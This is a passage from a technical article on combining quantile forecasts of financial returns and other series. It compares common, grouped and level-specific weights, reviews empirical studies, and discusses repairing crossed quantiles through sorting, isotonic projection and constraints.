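The density of the quantile average is a harmonic mean, which small values pull down. Fakoor and colleagues prove that when two models' tails differ in thickness, this density becomes negligible compared with the thicker-tailed density far enough out, provided the thicker-tailed density is log-concave, as the normal is. The probability average keeps a fixed share of the thicker tail.

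Student's t, the usual choice for returns, is not log-concave, and the effect is milder for it. Suppose we average the quantiles of a normal model and a t model with 4 degrees of freedom, with equal weights. Far into the tail, the t quantile is so much larger than the normal one that the combined quantile is about half the t quantile. The combination's tail probability is then about (1/2)⁴, or one-sixteenth, of the t model's, whereas averaging the probabilities would give half. So the quantile average's tail decays at the same rate as the t model's, but it still makes extreme losses look much rarer.

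### What separate weights cost

Common weights can be estimated more precisely because they use returns from the whole distribution. Take two normal models with mean zero and slightly different volatilities, 1,000 independent normal returns, and weights that sum to one but may be negative. In large samples, estimating a weight at the 1% level alone adds about 0.70% to the expected loss there, as in the earlier calculation. A common weight that minimises the total loss over all levels adds 0.17% at the 1% level. At the 5% level, the figures are 0.22% and 0.08%.

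The common weight does better because returns on ordinary days help estimate volatility, and under a normal distribution volatility determines the 1% quantile. If the assumed shape is wrong, volatility no longer gives the correct quantile, and the common weight can leave a lasting error in the tail. A separate weight is then worthwhile if it removes an error of more than about 0.1 standard deviations at the 1% level, or about 0.05 at the 5% level.

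### A simulated example

A small simulation shows how separate weights can fit better and still be hard to trust. The outcome is the sum of two predictors and a random error, and 48 further predictors are irrelevant. The error has a normal left tail and a right tail from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so its 1% quantile is −2.33 and its 99% quantile is +4.54. Three models, all with a lasso penalty, use 300 observations to forecast 23 levels from 1% to 99%:

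- the mean model forecasts the mean and assumes a normal distribution around it;
- the five-level model runs quantile regressions at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and extends them to the other levels using normal tails;
- the full model runs a quantile regression at each of the 23 levels.

Another 300 observations determine the weights. The grouped scheme in the table has one set of weights for the three lowest levels, another for the middle 17 and a third for the three highest.

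| Scheme | Weights | Total loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 | 2,348.7 | |
| Grouped | 9 | 2,342.1 | 0.3% |
| Separate | 69 | 2,325.6 | 1.0% |

The grouped weights make sense. In the lower tail, all the weight goes to the five-level model, whose assumption of a normal tail is correct there. In the upper tail, 57% goes to the full model, the only one that estimates the most extreme levels directly.

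The separate weights are harder to interpret. The weight on the five-level model is 0.96 at the 5% level, 0 at 10% and 0.99 at 15%, although nothing about the true distribution changes abruptly at 10%. It probably matters little which of the five-level model and the full model has the weight at 10%, because both run a quantile regression at exactly that level and their forecasts there should be nearly identical.

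The reduction in loss also overstates the benefit of separate weights, because the weights were fitted and the loss was measured on the same 300 outcomes. As with selection by level, letting the weights differ could not have raised the loss on those outcomes. Even a useless coefficient lowers the loss on the data used to fit it, by about τ(1−τ)/(2f(q)) on average. The total loss fell by 23, and two free weights at each of the 23 levels would lower it by about 16 even if they were useless. The effect here is smaller than 16, because the common weights had already fitted some of the noise and the weights cannot be negative. But noise could still explain a large part of the 1% gain, and only new data would show how much.

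### Between the two extremes

The simplest compromise is to group the quantile levels and give each group its own set of weights. A bank could use one set for the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels and another for the rest of the distribution. The forecaster should choose the groups based on what they know about the models, such as where one of them assumes a normal tail. Trying many groupings and keeping the best would reintroduce the overfitting.

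Smoothing avoids fixed boundaries between groups. The forecaster estimates weights at all levels together and adds a penalty for changes between neighbouring levels, for example

λ Σₘ Σₖ [wₘ(τₖ₊₁) − wₘ(τₖ)]².

With λ = 0 the weights are separate, and as λ grows they approach common weights. The forecaster can choose λ by rolling-origin validation. The penalty would be large for a weight that jumps from 0.96 to 0 and back, but small for a steady shift from one model in the tail to another at the centre. In the t-distribution example the true best weights do jump, so smoothing would sacrifice some accuracy to make the weights more stable.

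In *CRPS learning*, Berrisch and Ziel use splines to make each model's weight a smooth curve over the quantile levels, and they update the weights after each outcome according to the pinball loss at each level. Among other applications, they use the method to forecast the price of European emission allowances.

When weights at several levels are updated online by multiplying each one by exp(−φ × loss), with the same φ at every level, they move much more slowly in the tail, where losses are small. Suppose one model's loss is 2% higher than another's at every level, with returns in percentage points and φ = 1. After 1,000 days, the better model's weight is more than 99.9% at the median but only about 63% at the 1% level. Some extra caution in the tail is sensible, because the evidence there is noisier, but under this rule the amount is just a by-product of the size of the losses. Berrisch and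 Ziel's method adapts the speed to the data instead.

### Where the signal is strong

Fakoor and colleagues compared the schemes on 34 public data sets. They combined six models, three neural networks and three based on decision trees, and averaged the results over five random splits of each data set. More flexible weights generally gave lower losses, and the most flexible scheme, with fine local weights, did best overall. Two methods that run a quantile regression on the models' forecasts at each level came next on average. They were up to 50% worse than the most flexible scheme on some data sets and not clearly better on any.

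The gains were largest where the signal was strong. Fakoor and colleagues measured signal strength by the share of the outcome's variance that the median forecast explained. They note that simple averages of quantiles have won several forecasting competitions, and suggest that those problems may have been too hard for complex schemes to show an advantage. Daily returns would be at the bottom of this measure, since a median forecast explains almost none of their variance. The measure understates how predictable returns are, because it leaves out volatility. Still, a forecaster with 1,000 days of returns is very unlikely to estimate 58,806 weights accurately.

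Using data on the strength of concrete, Fakoor and colleagues plotted model weights that could vary with both the predictor values and the quantile level. Across six sets of predictor values, the favoured models changed from one set to the next, but within each set the weights were mostly similar across levels. For returns, this suggests that letting weights depend on market conditions could matter more than letting them depend on the level, though the evidence comes from a single data set unrelated to markets.

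Electricity prices are closer to returns, and here the results clearly reverse between levels. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, forecast British day-ahead prices for every hour of 2025. Their first two candidates were a neural network and a quantile regression forest, which takes its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions and can therefore reproduce past price spikes. They combined the two using a separate quantile regression at each level, then added a third candidate based on linear regressions. The table shows the pinball losses in pounds per megawatt-hour.

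| Forecast | 5% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.17 | 3.48 | 3.94 | 2.91 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Forest | 1.17 | 3.71 | 4.19 | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| Both combined | 1.06 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 2.71 | 1.81 | 1.15 |
| All three combined | 1.06 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.80 | 1.15 |

The network forecast the central quantiles better, and the forest forecast the upper tail better. In the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200, the network's 90% interval contained the price 12% of the time, compared with 71% for the forest and 65% for the combinations.

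The weights partly followed this pattern. The network typically had a larger weight than the forest from 30% to 80%, and the forest had the larger weight at 90% and 95%. But the forest also had the larger weight at 10% and 20%, where the network's loss in 2025 was lower. The third candidate's typical weight rose from about 0.10 at the 5%, 90% and 95% levels to about 0.24 between the median and 70%.

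Combining the two models lowered the CRPS far more than picking the better one at each level could have. Across all eleven levels in the table, picking with hindsight would have lowered it only from the network's 5.59 to 5.56, while combining lowered it to 5.23. The models evidently made different errors at every level, including those where one was clearly better. The main comparison doesn't include a combination with equal weights or with the same weights at every level, so we don't know how much the level-specific weights contributed. Most of them were fairly close to a half, so an equal average might have achieved much of the gain.

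Agrawal and O'Sullivan also had far more data than most forecasters of daily returns. Their first weights used six months of hourly prices, or 4,416 observations, of which about 220 should lie above a correct 95% forecast. Collecting as many exceedances of a daily 5% Value-at-Risk forecast would take more than 17 years. The signal was also stronger. The three-model combination had a CRPS 67% lower than that of a benchmark using past prices at the same hour, compared with the 22% gain from knowing volatility in the example of calm and stormy days.

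### Economic growth

In *Quantile combination*, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024) report large gains from using different weights at each quantile level to forecast US GDP growth. They ran nine sets of quantile regressions, each using past growth and one other indicator, such as financial conditions, consumer sentiment or housing permits. At each of 17 levels from 10% to 90%, they weighted the nine forecasts by the inverse of their past losses. They then fitted a skewed t distribution to the combined quantiles.

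The test covered 97 quarters from 1995 to 2019. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the combination's CRPS was 59% lower than that of an equal-weighted combination, 38% lower than that of a combination with weights chosen to maximise past log scores, and 32% lower than that of Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their posterior probabilities. For forecasts one year ahead, the reductions were 48%, 15% and 10%.

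These gains do not show that level-specific weights help, because the competing methods also differed in other ways. They combined linear models, whereas Aastveit and colleagues combined quantile regressions, and they averaged densities instead of quantiles. The robustness checks, including those in the appendices, change the estimation window, how densities are built, the release of GDP data and the sample period, but they keep the same kind of competing methods. A fair test would combine the same nine quantile regressions using either the same weights at every level or equal weights.

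The published weights give some idea of how that test might turn out. At the 10% level one year ahead, the final weights ranged from 0.075 to 0.141, compared with 0.111 for equal weights. An equal average of the same regressions would have given almost the same forecast, so the level-specific weights can explain little of the gain at that level.

Elsewhere the weights differed more between levels but were unstable. In the one-quarter forecasts, the weight on the model with residential investment was 0.07 at the 25% level and 0.52 at the 75% level. At the 10% level, the weight on the consumer sentiment model was 0.09 when Aastveit and colleagues measured growth by the second GDP release and 0.79 when they used the latest release. For the median one year ahead, the weight on the unemployment model rose from 0.13 to 0.85 when they replaced the expanding estimation window with a rolling one.

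The weighting formula may be responsible. Inverse-loss weights are normally close to equal, but the formula in *Quantile combination*, as written, sums the reciprocals of each quarter's loss instead of taking the reciprocal of the average loss. A single quarter in which a forecast is almost exactly right can then greatly increase that model's weight. For example, if two models have a loss of 0.2 in each of 97 quarters, except for one quarter in which one model's loss is 0.001, that model gets about three times the other's weight. Forecasters of returns should average the losses before taking the reciprocal.

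Aastveit and colleagues left out levels below 10% and above 90% because so few outcomes would fall there. A correct 10% forecast has about ten exceedances in 97 quarters, as does a correct 1% forecast in 1,000 trading days, or roughly four years. By their standard, that would be only just enough data for separate weights at the 1% level.

### Oil prices

Oil prices provide the strongest case for weights that differ between the tails. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis, 2026) compares two models that use the same predictors to forecast changes in the real monthly price of oil up to a year ahead, at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. One estimates separate coefficients at each quantile level, and the other is a stochastic volatility model.

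With an index of macroeconomic uncertainty as a predictor, the quantile model's loss from 2008 to 2025 was 4 to 23% lower than the volatility model's at the 10% level, depending on the horizon. At the 90% level it was 19 to 53% higher. Bjørnland and colleagues suggest that price collapses build up through visible financial stress, while price spikes often come from supply disruptions that are harder to foresee.

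With an index of financial uncertainty as the predictor, the best fixed weight on the quantile model at the 10% level was 1 at seven of the twelve horizons and above 0.5 at the rest. At the 90% level, it was about 0.5 at horizons beyond four months, even though the volatility model was better on its own. These weights come from the test period, so no forecaster could have known them in advance.

The next table shows combinations that a forecaster could have used at the time. Each figure is the combination's average loss divided by that of the volatility model alone, so values below 1 are improvements. "Recent losses" weights the two models in inverse proportion to their losses over the last 50 months, and "optimised" uses the weight that would have worked best over the last 75 months. Both methods set weights separately at each level.

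| Predictor and weights | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, 0.5 at every level | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, recent losses | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, optimised | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Financial uncertainty, 0.5 at every level | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Financial uncertainty, recent losses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Financial uncertainty, optimised | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

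Weighting by recent losses made no visible difference on average. Even if one model's loss is 20% lower than the other's, inverse-loss weights are only 0.56 and 0.44.

Optimised weights lowered the loss by a further 7 percentage points at the 10% level with both predictors, but raised it by 2 to 4 points at the 90% level. Bjørnland and colleagues suggest that the optimised weights may overfit in the right tail. These weights also change over time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting weights differ by level. Still, one would expect a gain at the 10% level, because the quantile model should have most of the weight there. With macroeconomic uncertainty as the predictor, the quantile model alone had an average relative loss of about 0.81 at that level, nearly as good as the optimised combination's 0.79.

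A window of 75 months contains only seven or eight outcomes below a correct 10% forecast. That was enough to find a good weight when the two models' losses differed by around 20%. A window of 750 daily returns contains about as many outcomes below a correct 1% forecast, but the models being compared might have losses that differ by only 2%. With so small a difference, separate weights at the 1% level would mostly reflect chance, and weights shared with the 2.5% and 5% levels would usually be safer.

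## Selected or combined quantiles that cross

Suppose selection by level picks model A at the 5% level, where it forecasts −1.9%, and model B at the 2.5% level, where it forecasts −1.8%. Together, the forecasts imply a 5% probability of a return below −1.9% but only a 2.5% probability of a return below −1.8%. This is impossible because every return below −1.9% is also below −1.8%.

Selected quantiles can cross even when each model is coherent on its own. Suppose model A forecasts −2.3% at the 2.5% level and −1.9% at the 5% level, while model B forecasts −1.8% and −1.5%. Each pair roughly matches the quantiles of a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.16% for A and 0.92% for B. But if the forecaster uses B at the 2.5% level and A at the 5% level, the quantiles cross, because −1.8% is higher than −1.9%.

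For normal models with a mean of zero, the forecasts at 2.5% and 5% cross when the model used at 5% has a volatility more than 19% higher than the model used at 2.5%, since 1.96/1.645 = 1.19. The threshold is 41% for the 1% and 5% levels, and only 6% for the 4% and 5% levels. A forecaster who needs 99 levels will therefore see many more crossings than a bank that reports two or three.

### Which combinations can cross

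Combined forecasts cannot cross if the weights are non-negative and the same at every quantile level, and each model's own forecasts are in order. Each model's 2.5% forecast is then at or below its 5% forecast, and multiplying both by the same non-negative weight and summing over models preserves that order. Negative weights remove this guarantee, and so does a separate intercept at each level.

A candidate model's own quantiles may cross if it estimates each level separately, as CAViaR and linear quantile regression do. Szendrei (2025), in *Crossing penalised CAViaR*, points out that CAViaR is especially prone to this because the quantile at one level may react quickly to news while the quantile at an adjacent level barely moves.

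Level-specific weights can cross even when every candidate is in order. Let A's weight be w at the 2.5% level and v at the 5% level, with the rest on B. The combined 5% forecast minus the combined 2.5% forecast is

0.4v + 0.3(1 − v) − 0.5(v − w).

The first two terms are the average gap between the models' own quantiles. The last term is the change in A's weight times the distance between the models' 2.5% forecasts. With w = 0.1 and v = 0.9, the result is −0.01, so the forecasts just cross. Selecting a model by level is the extreme case, with w = 0 and v = 1, and gives −0.1.

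The more the models disagree on a given day, the smaller the change in weight needed to make the combined quantiles cross. If two normal models with mean zero each get a weight of 0.5 at the 5% level, model A's weight at the 2.5% level has to lie between 0.42 and 0.58 to rule out a crossing on every possible day. The estimated weights in the earlier simulation, which jump from 0.96 to 0 between neighbouring levels, are far outside any such range.

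### Sorting and isotonic projection

The usual repair is to reorder the forecasts without changing the models or weights. *Sorting* puts the forecasts in increasing order and assigns the lowest to the lowest quantile level, the next lowest to the next level, and so on. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) does this whenever its separately fitted quantile regressions cross.

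*Isotonic projection* finds the ordered list with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original. The forecaster starts at the lowest quantile level and moves up. When a forecast is below the one before it, the forecaster replaces both with their average. If that average is below the forecast before the pair, the forecaster replaces all three with their average, and so on until the list is in order.

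The table shows both repairs applied to the forecasts of A and B, together with a third model's forecasts at the 1% and 10% quantile levels. The true quantiles are those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%.

| Level | As chosen | Sorted | Isotonic | True quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.40% | −2.40% | −2.40% | −2.33% |
| 2.5% | −1.80% | −1.90% | −1.85% | −1.96% |
| 5% | −1.90% | −1.80% | −1.85% | −1.64% |
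| 10% | −1.30% | −1.30% | −1.30% | −1.28% |
| Root mean square error | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | |

### Two guarantees

The improvement in the last row is no accident of the numbers. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, prove that sorting never moves a set of quantile forecasts further from the true quantiles:

‖sorted − true‖ₚ ≤ ‖original − true‖ₚ for every p ≥ 1.

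The distance can be the average absolute error (p = 1), the root mean square error (p = 2) or the largest error at any level (p = ∞). The result holds for any forecasts, however bad, from any source, including quantiles taken from several models.

The other guarantee concerns the score. Fakoor and colleagues prove that neither sorting nor isotonic projection can raise the pinball loss summed over the levels, whatever the return turns out to be. For sorting, it is enough to check one pair of crossed forecasts, because a series of swaps can sort any list. If q₁ is the forecast at the lower level τ₁ and lies above q₂, the forecast at τ₂, their algebra shows that swapping them lowers the total loss by exactly

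(τ₂ − τ₁) × (q₁ − q₂).

In the example, this gain is 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025 percentage points on both calm days and crash days. It is about 1.5% of the expected loss at those two levels and occurs only on days when the forecasts cross. Gains are typically small. In Fakoor and colleagues' experiments, every way of removing crossings helped on average, but by much less than the choice of combination method.

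*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the original loss. This is consistent with the guarantee, because separately fitted regressions minimise the loss only among straight lines. Sorting switches from one line to another where they cross, and the resulting bent curves can have a lower total loss than any straight lines.

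Isotonic projection reduces the loss by half as much as sorting on most days, and by more than half as much when the return lands between the two crossed forecasts. If extra loss grows roughly with the square of the miss, sorting has the lower expected total loss unless the forecasts cross by more than twice the true gap between the quantiles. Here they cross by 0.10 and the true gap is 0.32, so sorting is better. Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same ranking in simulations based on the earnings of Vietnam veterans, where sorting reduced the estimation error by up to 14% and did better than isotonic projection by up to 4 percentage points. They attribute this to isotonic projection making the curve flat where the forecasts crossed, whereas real quantile curves are usually steep.

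### The loss at one level can still rise

Both guarantees cover the levels together. A bank that needs only the 1% forecast can end up worse off.

Suppose returns are standard normal and the model chosen at 1% correctly forecasts −2.33%, but the model chosen at 2.5% forecasts −2.60%, which is far too low. The next table gives the expected pinball loss after each repair. The loss at each level is shown as a percentage above the true quantile's loss, and the total is in percentage points.

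| | 1% forecast | 2.5% forecast | Extra loss at 1% | Extra loss at 2.5% | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As chosen | −2.33% | −2.60% | 0.0% | 13.7% | 0.0931 |
| Sorted | −2.60% | −2.33% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 0.0891 |
| Isotonic | −2.465% | −2.465% | 0.9% | 9.3% | 0.0907 |

Sorting lowers the total by moving part of the error from the 2.5% level to the 1% level. The bank's 1% Value-at-Risk rises from 2.33% to 2.60%, and exceedances drop to 0.5% of days.

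Unequal weights on the levels can break the guarantee too. If a bank gives the 1% level three times the weight of the 2.5% level, sorting crossed forecasts at those levels raises its weighted loss on every day when the return is above both, which is nearly every day. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) scores forecasts with three sets of weights, one of which stresses the left tail, and still reports that sorting helped almost all of its estimators.

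A forecaster who cares mainly about the 1% level should leave that forecast alone and adjust the others. One way is to take a cumulative maximum, which raises each forecast to at least the highest forecast at any lower level. In the table's example, this would set both forecasts to −2.33% and give a total loss of 0.0883, lower than either repair. The method does badly when the 1% forecast is much too high, because it raises the neighbouring forecasts too. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026), which forecasts stock prices, found no significant difference in average pinball loss between sorting, a cumulative maximum and its own projection method, though the projection changed the forecasts less.

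Sorting crossed quantiles or applying isotonic projection can also leave some level with the wrong long-run coverage, as Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*. They study a rule, similar to the adaptive CAViaR model, that gives the right exceedance rate in the long run. When they ran it separately at each level on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, the quantiles crossed at 87% of time steps. Their solution publishes the isotonic projection but keeps the unordered forecasts, and updates them according to whether the outcome fell below the *published* ones. A forecaster who selects by level can apply the same principle by validating the repaired forecasts, since those are the ones the bank will use.

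### Constraints while fitting the weights

The forecaster can also prevent crossings when estimating level-specific weights. The estimation minimises the total pinball loss as before, but only over weights that keep the combined forecasts in order on every day in a chosen set. In the example with A and B, the condition is

v ≤ 0.75 + 1.25w.

If A gets no weight at 2.5%, its weight at 5% can be at most 0.75. At that limit, both combined forecasts are −1.8%. If the sample also includes a turbulent day on which A forecasts −4.6% at the 2.5% level and −3.8% at the 5% level, while B's forecasts are unchanged, the limit on A's weight at 5% falls to 0.13. A single day of strong disagreement between A and B can thus determine the weights for the whole sample.

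Such constraints shrink the weights at different quantile levels towards common values, which may help when the separate weights are mostly noise. But they are guaranteed to prevent crossing only on the days for which they are imposed. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* notes that its standard constraints prevent crossings in the fitting sample but not necessarily in forecasts. Since tomorrow's candidate forecasts are known today, the forecaster can impose the constraints on them too and refit, or sort any quantiles that still cross.

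In a milder version, Szendrei fits CAViaR at several levels together and adds a penalty for the average distance by which neighbouring quantiles cross. The penalty usually made the estimated coefficients more accurate in simulations with a correctly specified model. Constraining a misspecified model was less successful. In one simulation with 200 observations, a quantile regression that ignored the persistence of quantiles had an average coefficient bias of 0.40 at the 10% level with non-crossing constraints and 0.37 without them. Szendrei concludes that forecasters should enforce non-crossing only when they trust the model. Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Non-crossing convex quantile regression*, also prefer a penalty, because hard constraints may violate an intrinsic property of quantiles.

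### What frequent crossing reveals

An occasional crossing between close levels means little, but frequent crossings are worth investigating before the forecaster removes them by sorting the quantiles. Chernozhukov and colleagues distinguish crossings due to sampling error, which fade as the sample grows, from those due to a misspecified model, which persist. They suggest checking whether the sorted curve stays inside a confidence band around the original curve. If it doesn't, the model is probably wrong.

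Selecting a model separately for each quantile level can produce quantiles that cross. If the selected model alternates between neighbouring levels, the most likely cause is noise in the selection, and the simplest fix is to use one model at those levels.

Crossings that cluster in time suggest that the models' volatility forecasts differ. If the crossings come just after a crash, the model used at the less extreme level probably raises its volatility forecast faster. If they come while the market is calming down, that model probably lowers its forecast more slowly. Sorting puts the quantiles in order but doesn't show which volatility forecast is right, which matters much more for the 1% forecast than a crossing of a tenth of a point.

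One way to address crossing is to use the same volatility at every level. In *Dynamic multiple standardised quantiles for asset returns*, Mitrodima and Oberoi (2025) fitted seven quantiles of S&P 500 returns separately and found that they spread out and drew closer together almost in proportion. They therefore model a common scale, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, and then each quantile relative to that scale. A forecaster could do something similar by averaging the candidates' volatilities with the same weights at every level and selecting only the *standardised* quantile by level. For A and B, the average volatility is 1.04%, A's standardised 5% quantile is −1.645 and B's standardised 2.5% quantile is −1.96. The 5% forecast becomes −1.71% and the 2.5% forecast −2.03%, so they no longer cross. However, the forecaster cannot then favour one model's volatility in the tail and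 another's at the centre.

### The shape between the levels

Sorted quantiles can still describe a strange distribution. The average density between two levels is the difference in probability divided by the gap between the forecasts. For the sorted forecasts in the first table, it is 3% per percentage point of return between the 1% and 2.5% quantiles, 25% between 2.5% and 5%, and 10% between 5% and 10%. The true figures are about 4%, 8% and 14%. The spliced forecasts put a spike in the tail around −1.85% only because forecasts from two models were joined there. Isotonic projection is worse in this respect, since it puts a probability of 2.5% on a return of exactly −1.85%.

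This matters to someone who simulates returns from the forecasts or needs the probability of a loss between two reported levels, but a bank that reports two quantiles can ignore it. The usual solution is to fit a smooth distribution to the final quantiles. Aastveit and colleagues fitted a skewed t, choosing its parameters so that its quantiles were as close as possible to the forecasts. The fitted quantiles can't cross, and the spike disappears.

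Fitting a normal distribution with mean zero to the four original forecasts by least squares gives a standard deviation of 1.02% and quantiles of −2.38%, −2.00%, −1.68% and −1.31%. These are closer to the truth than the sorted forecasts, but only because the returns in this example are normal. Applied to the exact quantiles of the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom used earlier, the same fit would put the 1% quantile at −2.37% instead of −2.65%, bringing back the error that selection by level was meant to remove.

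The smooth distribution therefore has to be flexible enough to keep any real differences between levels. A skewed t can have fat tails and lean to one side, but it has four parameters, so four quantiles are only just enough to determine it. It also assumes a single peak and extrapolates the far tail from the estimated quantiles, so below the lowest estimated level the forecast depends almost entirely on the chosen family.

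## What comparisons on return data show

To compare choosing with combining directly, a researcher would take one set of candidate models, select among them at each quantile level, average the same models' forecasts, and score both results on later returns. None of the studies in this section does this; they compare combinations with fixed single models or with other combinations. Often the single model is the one that performed best over the test period, which nobody could have known in advance.

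Storti and Wang (2021), in *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk*, come closest to addressing this question. They combine forecasts separately at each level and suggest using cross-validation to select one model per level as a possible extension. Some of the published figures also allow rough comparisons that are not in the studies.

### Subset sizes for the equity premium

Meligkotsidou, Panopoulou and colleagues, in *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*, select and combine forecasts at the same time. They forecast the quarterly US equity premium (the return on the S&P 500 minus the Treasury-bill rate) using 12 predictors, such as the dividend yield and inflation. Like Lee and Shin, they run a quantile regression on every subset of k predictors, which gives 66 regressions when k = 2, and combine the forecasts. The data start in 1947, the estimation window expands, and the test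 covers 212 quarters from 1965 to 2017.

They forecast up to five quantiles between the 10% and 90% levels, then merge them into a single forecast of the mean, for example

0.25 × q(25%) + 0.5 × q(50%) + 0.25 × q(75%).

The score is the out-of-sample R², the percentage by which the forecast's mean squared error is lower than that of the historical average. It measures the accuracy of the mean forecast, not of the quantiles. If the 25% forecast is one point too low and the 75% forecast is one point too high, the errors cancel and the R² is unchanged, even though the forecast distribution is too wide.

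The study's headline R² is 5.64%. Its introduction gives the R² of three rival methods as 4.10% for subsets of ordinary linear regressions, 4.06% for combinations of quantile regressions with one predictor each, and 3.58% for combinations of linear regressions with one predictor each. In the detailed results, the best version of the subset method reaches 4.29%, and the best combination of quantile regressions reaches 3.76%.

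However, the 5.64% comes from using k = 2 throughout, a value chosen in hindsight. That version also merges each regression's quantile forecasts into a mean forecast before combining the regressions, so it never combines different regressions' forecasts of the same quantile. The best version that does so has an R² of 5.58%, also with k = 2 chosen in hindsight.

Meligkotsidou and colleagues also choose k in real time, separately for each quantile level, by using the value that is most probable each quarter given the data so far. The likelihood in this calculation is highest at the coefficients that minimise the pinball loss, so the criterion suits the quantile level. With k chosen this way, the R² ranges from 1.69% to 4.67%, depending on how they combine the regressions, how they merge the quantiles and how strongly their prior favours small models. None of these versions beats the historical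 average at the 5% significance level in a Diebold–Mariano test, though the best has a p-value of 0.06.

The next table compares the real-time choice with using the same k at every level. The figures are R² in percent for forecasts that take the median across regressions at each level and then merge the quantiles with fixed weights. The last column gives results under two prior assumptions about how many predictors matter.

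| Quantiles merged | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k chosen by level in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 75% | 1.65 | 5.10 | 5.44 | 4.68 | 3.72 | 4.20 or 3.56 |
| 33%, 50%, 67% | 1.28 | 4.89 | 5.56 | 4.77 | 3.76 | 4.46 or 4.28 |
| 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% | 1.81 | 5.09 | 5.43 | 4.65 | 3.62 | 4.02 or 3.50 |

Choosing k separately for each quantile level did worse than using two, three or four predictors at every level. The comparison is a little unfair, since a forecaster in 1965 would not have known that k should lie between 2 and 4. A fairer test would compare it with choosing one k for all levels in real time, which the study doesn't do. Still, the results don't suggest that using a different k at each level helped. In the early years, the procedure sometimes picked very large values of k, which Meligkotsidou and colleagues attribute to weak information in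 the likelihood. They had only 72 quarters of data when the test began.

The return data support combining forecasts much more strongly than selecting them by quantile level. A linear regression on all 12 predictors had an R² of −16%. Eight of the 12 linear regressions with a single predictor also did worse than the historical average, and the best of them, which used the ratio of investment to capital, had an R² of 2.55%. All but three of the 66 real-time versions did better than that, even though this predictor was chosen with hindsight.

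The study uses tail quantiles only to forecast volatility for an investor who divides her money between stocks and Treasury bills. With k chosen in real time, her gain over a strategy based on the historical average was worth between 3.58% and 5.69% a year. One of the study's volatility measures is the distance between the 1% and 99% forecasts, divided by 4.65. In one typical version, using it instead of a ten-year rolling variance raised the gain from 4.94% to 5.46%. This is some evidence that the tail forecasts were useful, but a ten-year variance reacts very slowly, and at most three past returns lay below the 1% quantile at any time.

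### Separate weights for Value-at-Risk

Most work on combining Value-at-Risk forecasts has focused on how to estimate the weights. Halbleib and Pohlmeier (2012) estimated them in two ways, one based on conditional coverage and the other on quantile regression. Taylor (2020) combined forecasts of Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall as pairs, with weights based on a score for both. Storti and Wang combined only quantile forecasts, at three or five levels from 0.5% to 2.5%, then used a weighted average of the combined quantiles to forecast expected shortfall.

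The combined forecast at each level comes from a quantile regression of returns on eight models' forecasts, with an intercept and unrestricted weights. Any quantiles that cross are then sorted. Three of the models use GJR-GARCH volatility and three use EGARCH. Within each group, one model takes its quantile from a t distribution, another from past standardised returns, and the third from extreme value theory, which fits a separate distribution to the tail. The other two models are CAViaR and CARE. CARE is similar to CAViaR but is based on expectiles, which are the counterparts of quantiles under squared error.

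Storti and Wang tested the method on six stock indices, with about 1,900 days for estimation and 2,000 test days starting in January 2008. They report Value-at-Risk results only for the 2.5% level. The first two rows of the table give the pinball losses they report, summed over the test days. The last two rows are calculated from their results for the eight candidates.

| | S&P 500 | Hang Seng | FTSE 100 | DAX | SMI | ASX 200 | Average |
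|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 160.7 | 191.4 | 155.1 | 180.2 | 159.3 | 138.5 | 164.2 |
| EGARCH with past standardised returns | 163.7 | 193.6 | 153.0 | 179.5 | 157.5 | 138.4 | 164.3 |
| Best candidate for each index | 161.0 | 189.7 | 153.0 | 179.2 | 157.5 | 138.4 | 163.1 |
| Mean of the candidates' losses | 164.4 | 193.6 | 154.3 | 180.6 | 159.4 | 140.1 | 165.4 |

The combination has the lowest average loss of the methods compared, but only by 0.1. It beats every candidate on just one index, the S&P 500, and an EGARCH model does better than the combination on four of the six indices.

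The last two rows give the average loss for a forecaster who knew the best candidate for each index (163.1) and for one who picked candidates at random (165.4). The first is only 1.4% lower, and the combination achieved about half of that reduction. A forecaster who tried to pick the best model could also have done badly, because CARE was the best candidate for the Hang Seng but the worst for the S&P 500, the SMI and the ASX 200.

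Storti and Wang do not test an equal average of the eight models. Their "simple average" benchmark averages forecasts across quantile levels to approximate expected shortfall. But because the pinball loss is convex, the loss of an equal average of the models cannot exceed the figure in the last row of the table. On the FTSE 100, an equal average would therefore have beaten the combination, with a loss of at most 154.3 compared with 155.1. On the other indices, the published figures do not show which would have been better.

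The combination's exceedance rates missed the intended 2.5% by 0.28 percentage points on average, the smallest deviation of any method, with CARE next at 0.31. The GJR and EGARCH models with t errors had exceedances on 3.1% to 4.2% of days. As in Bayer's study, the intercept may partly explain the combination's relatively good coverage.

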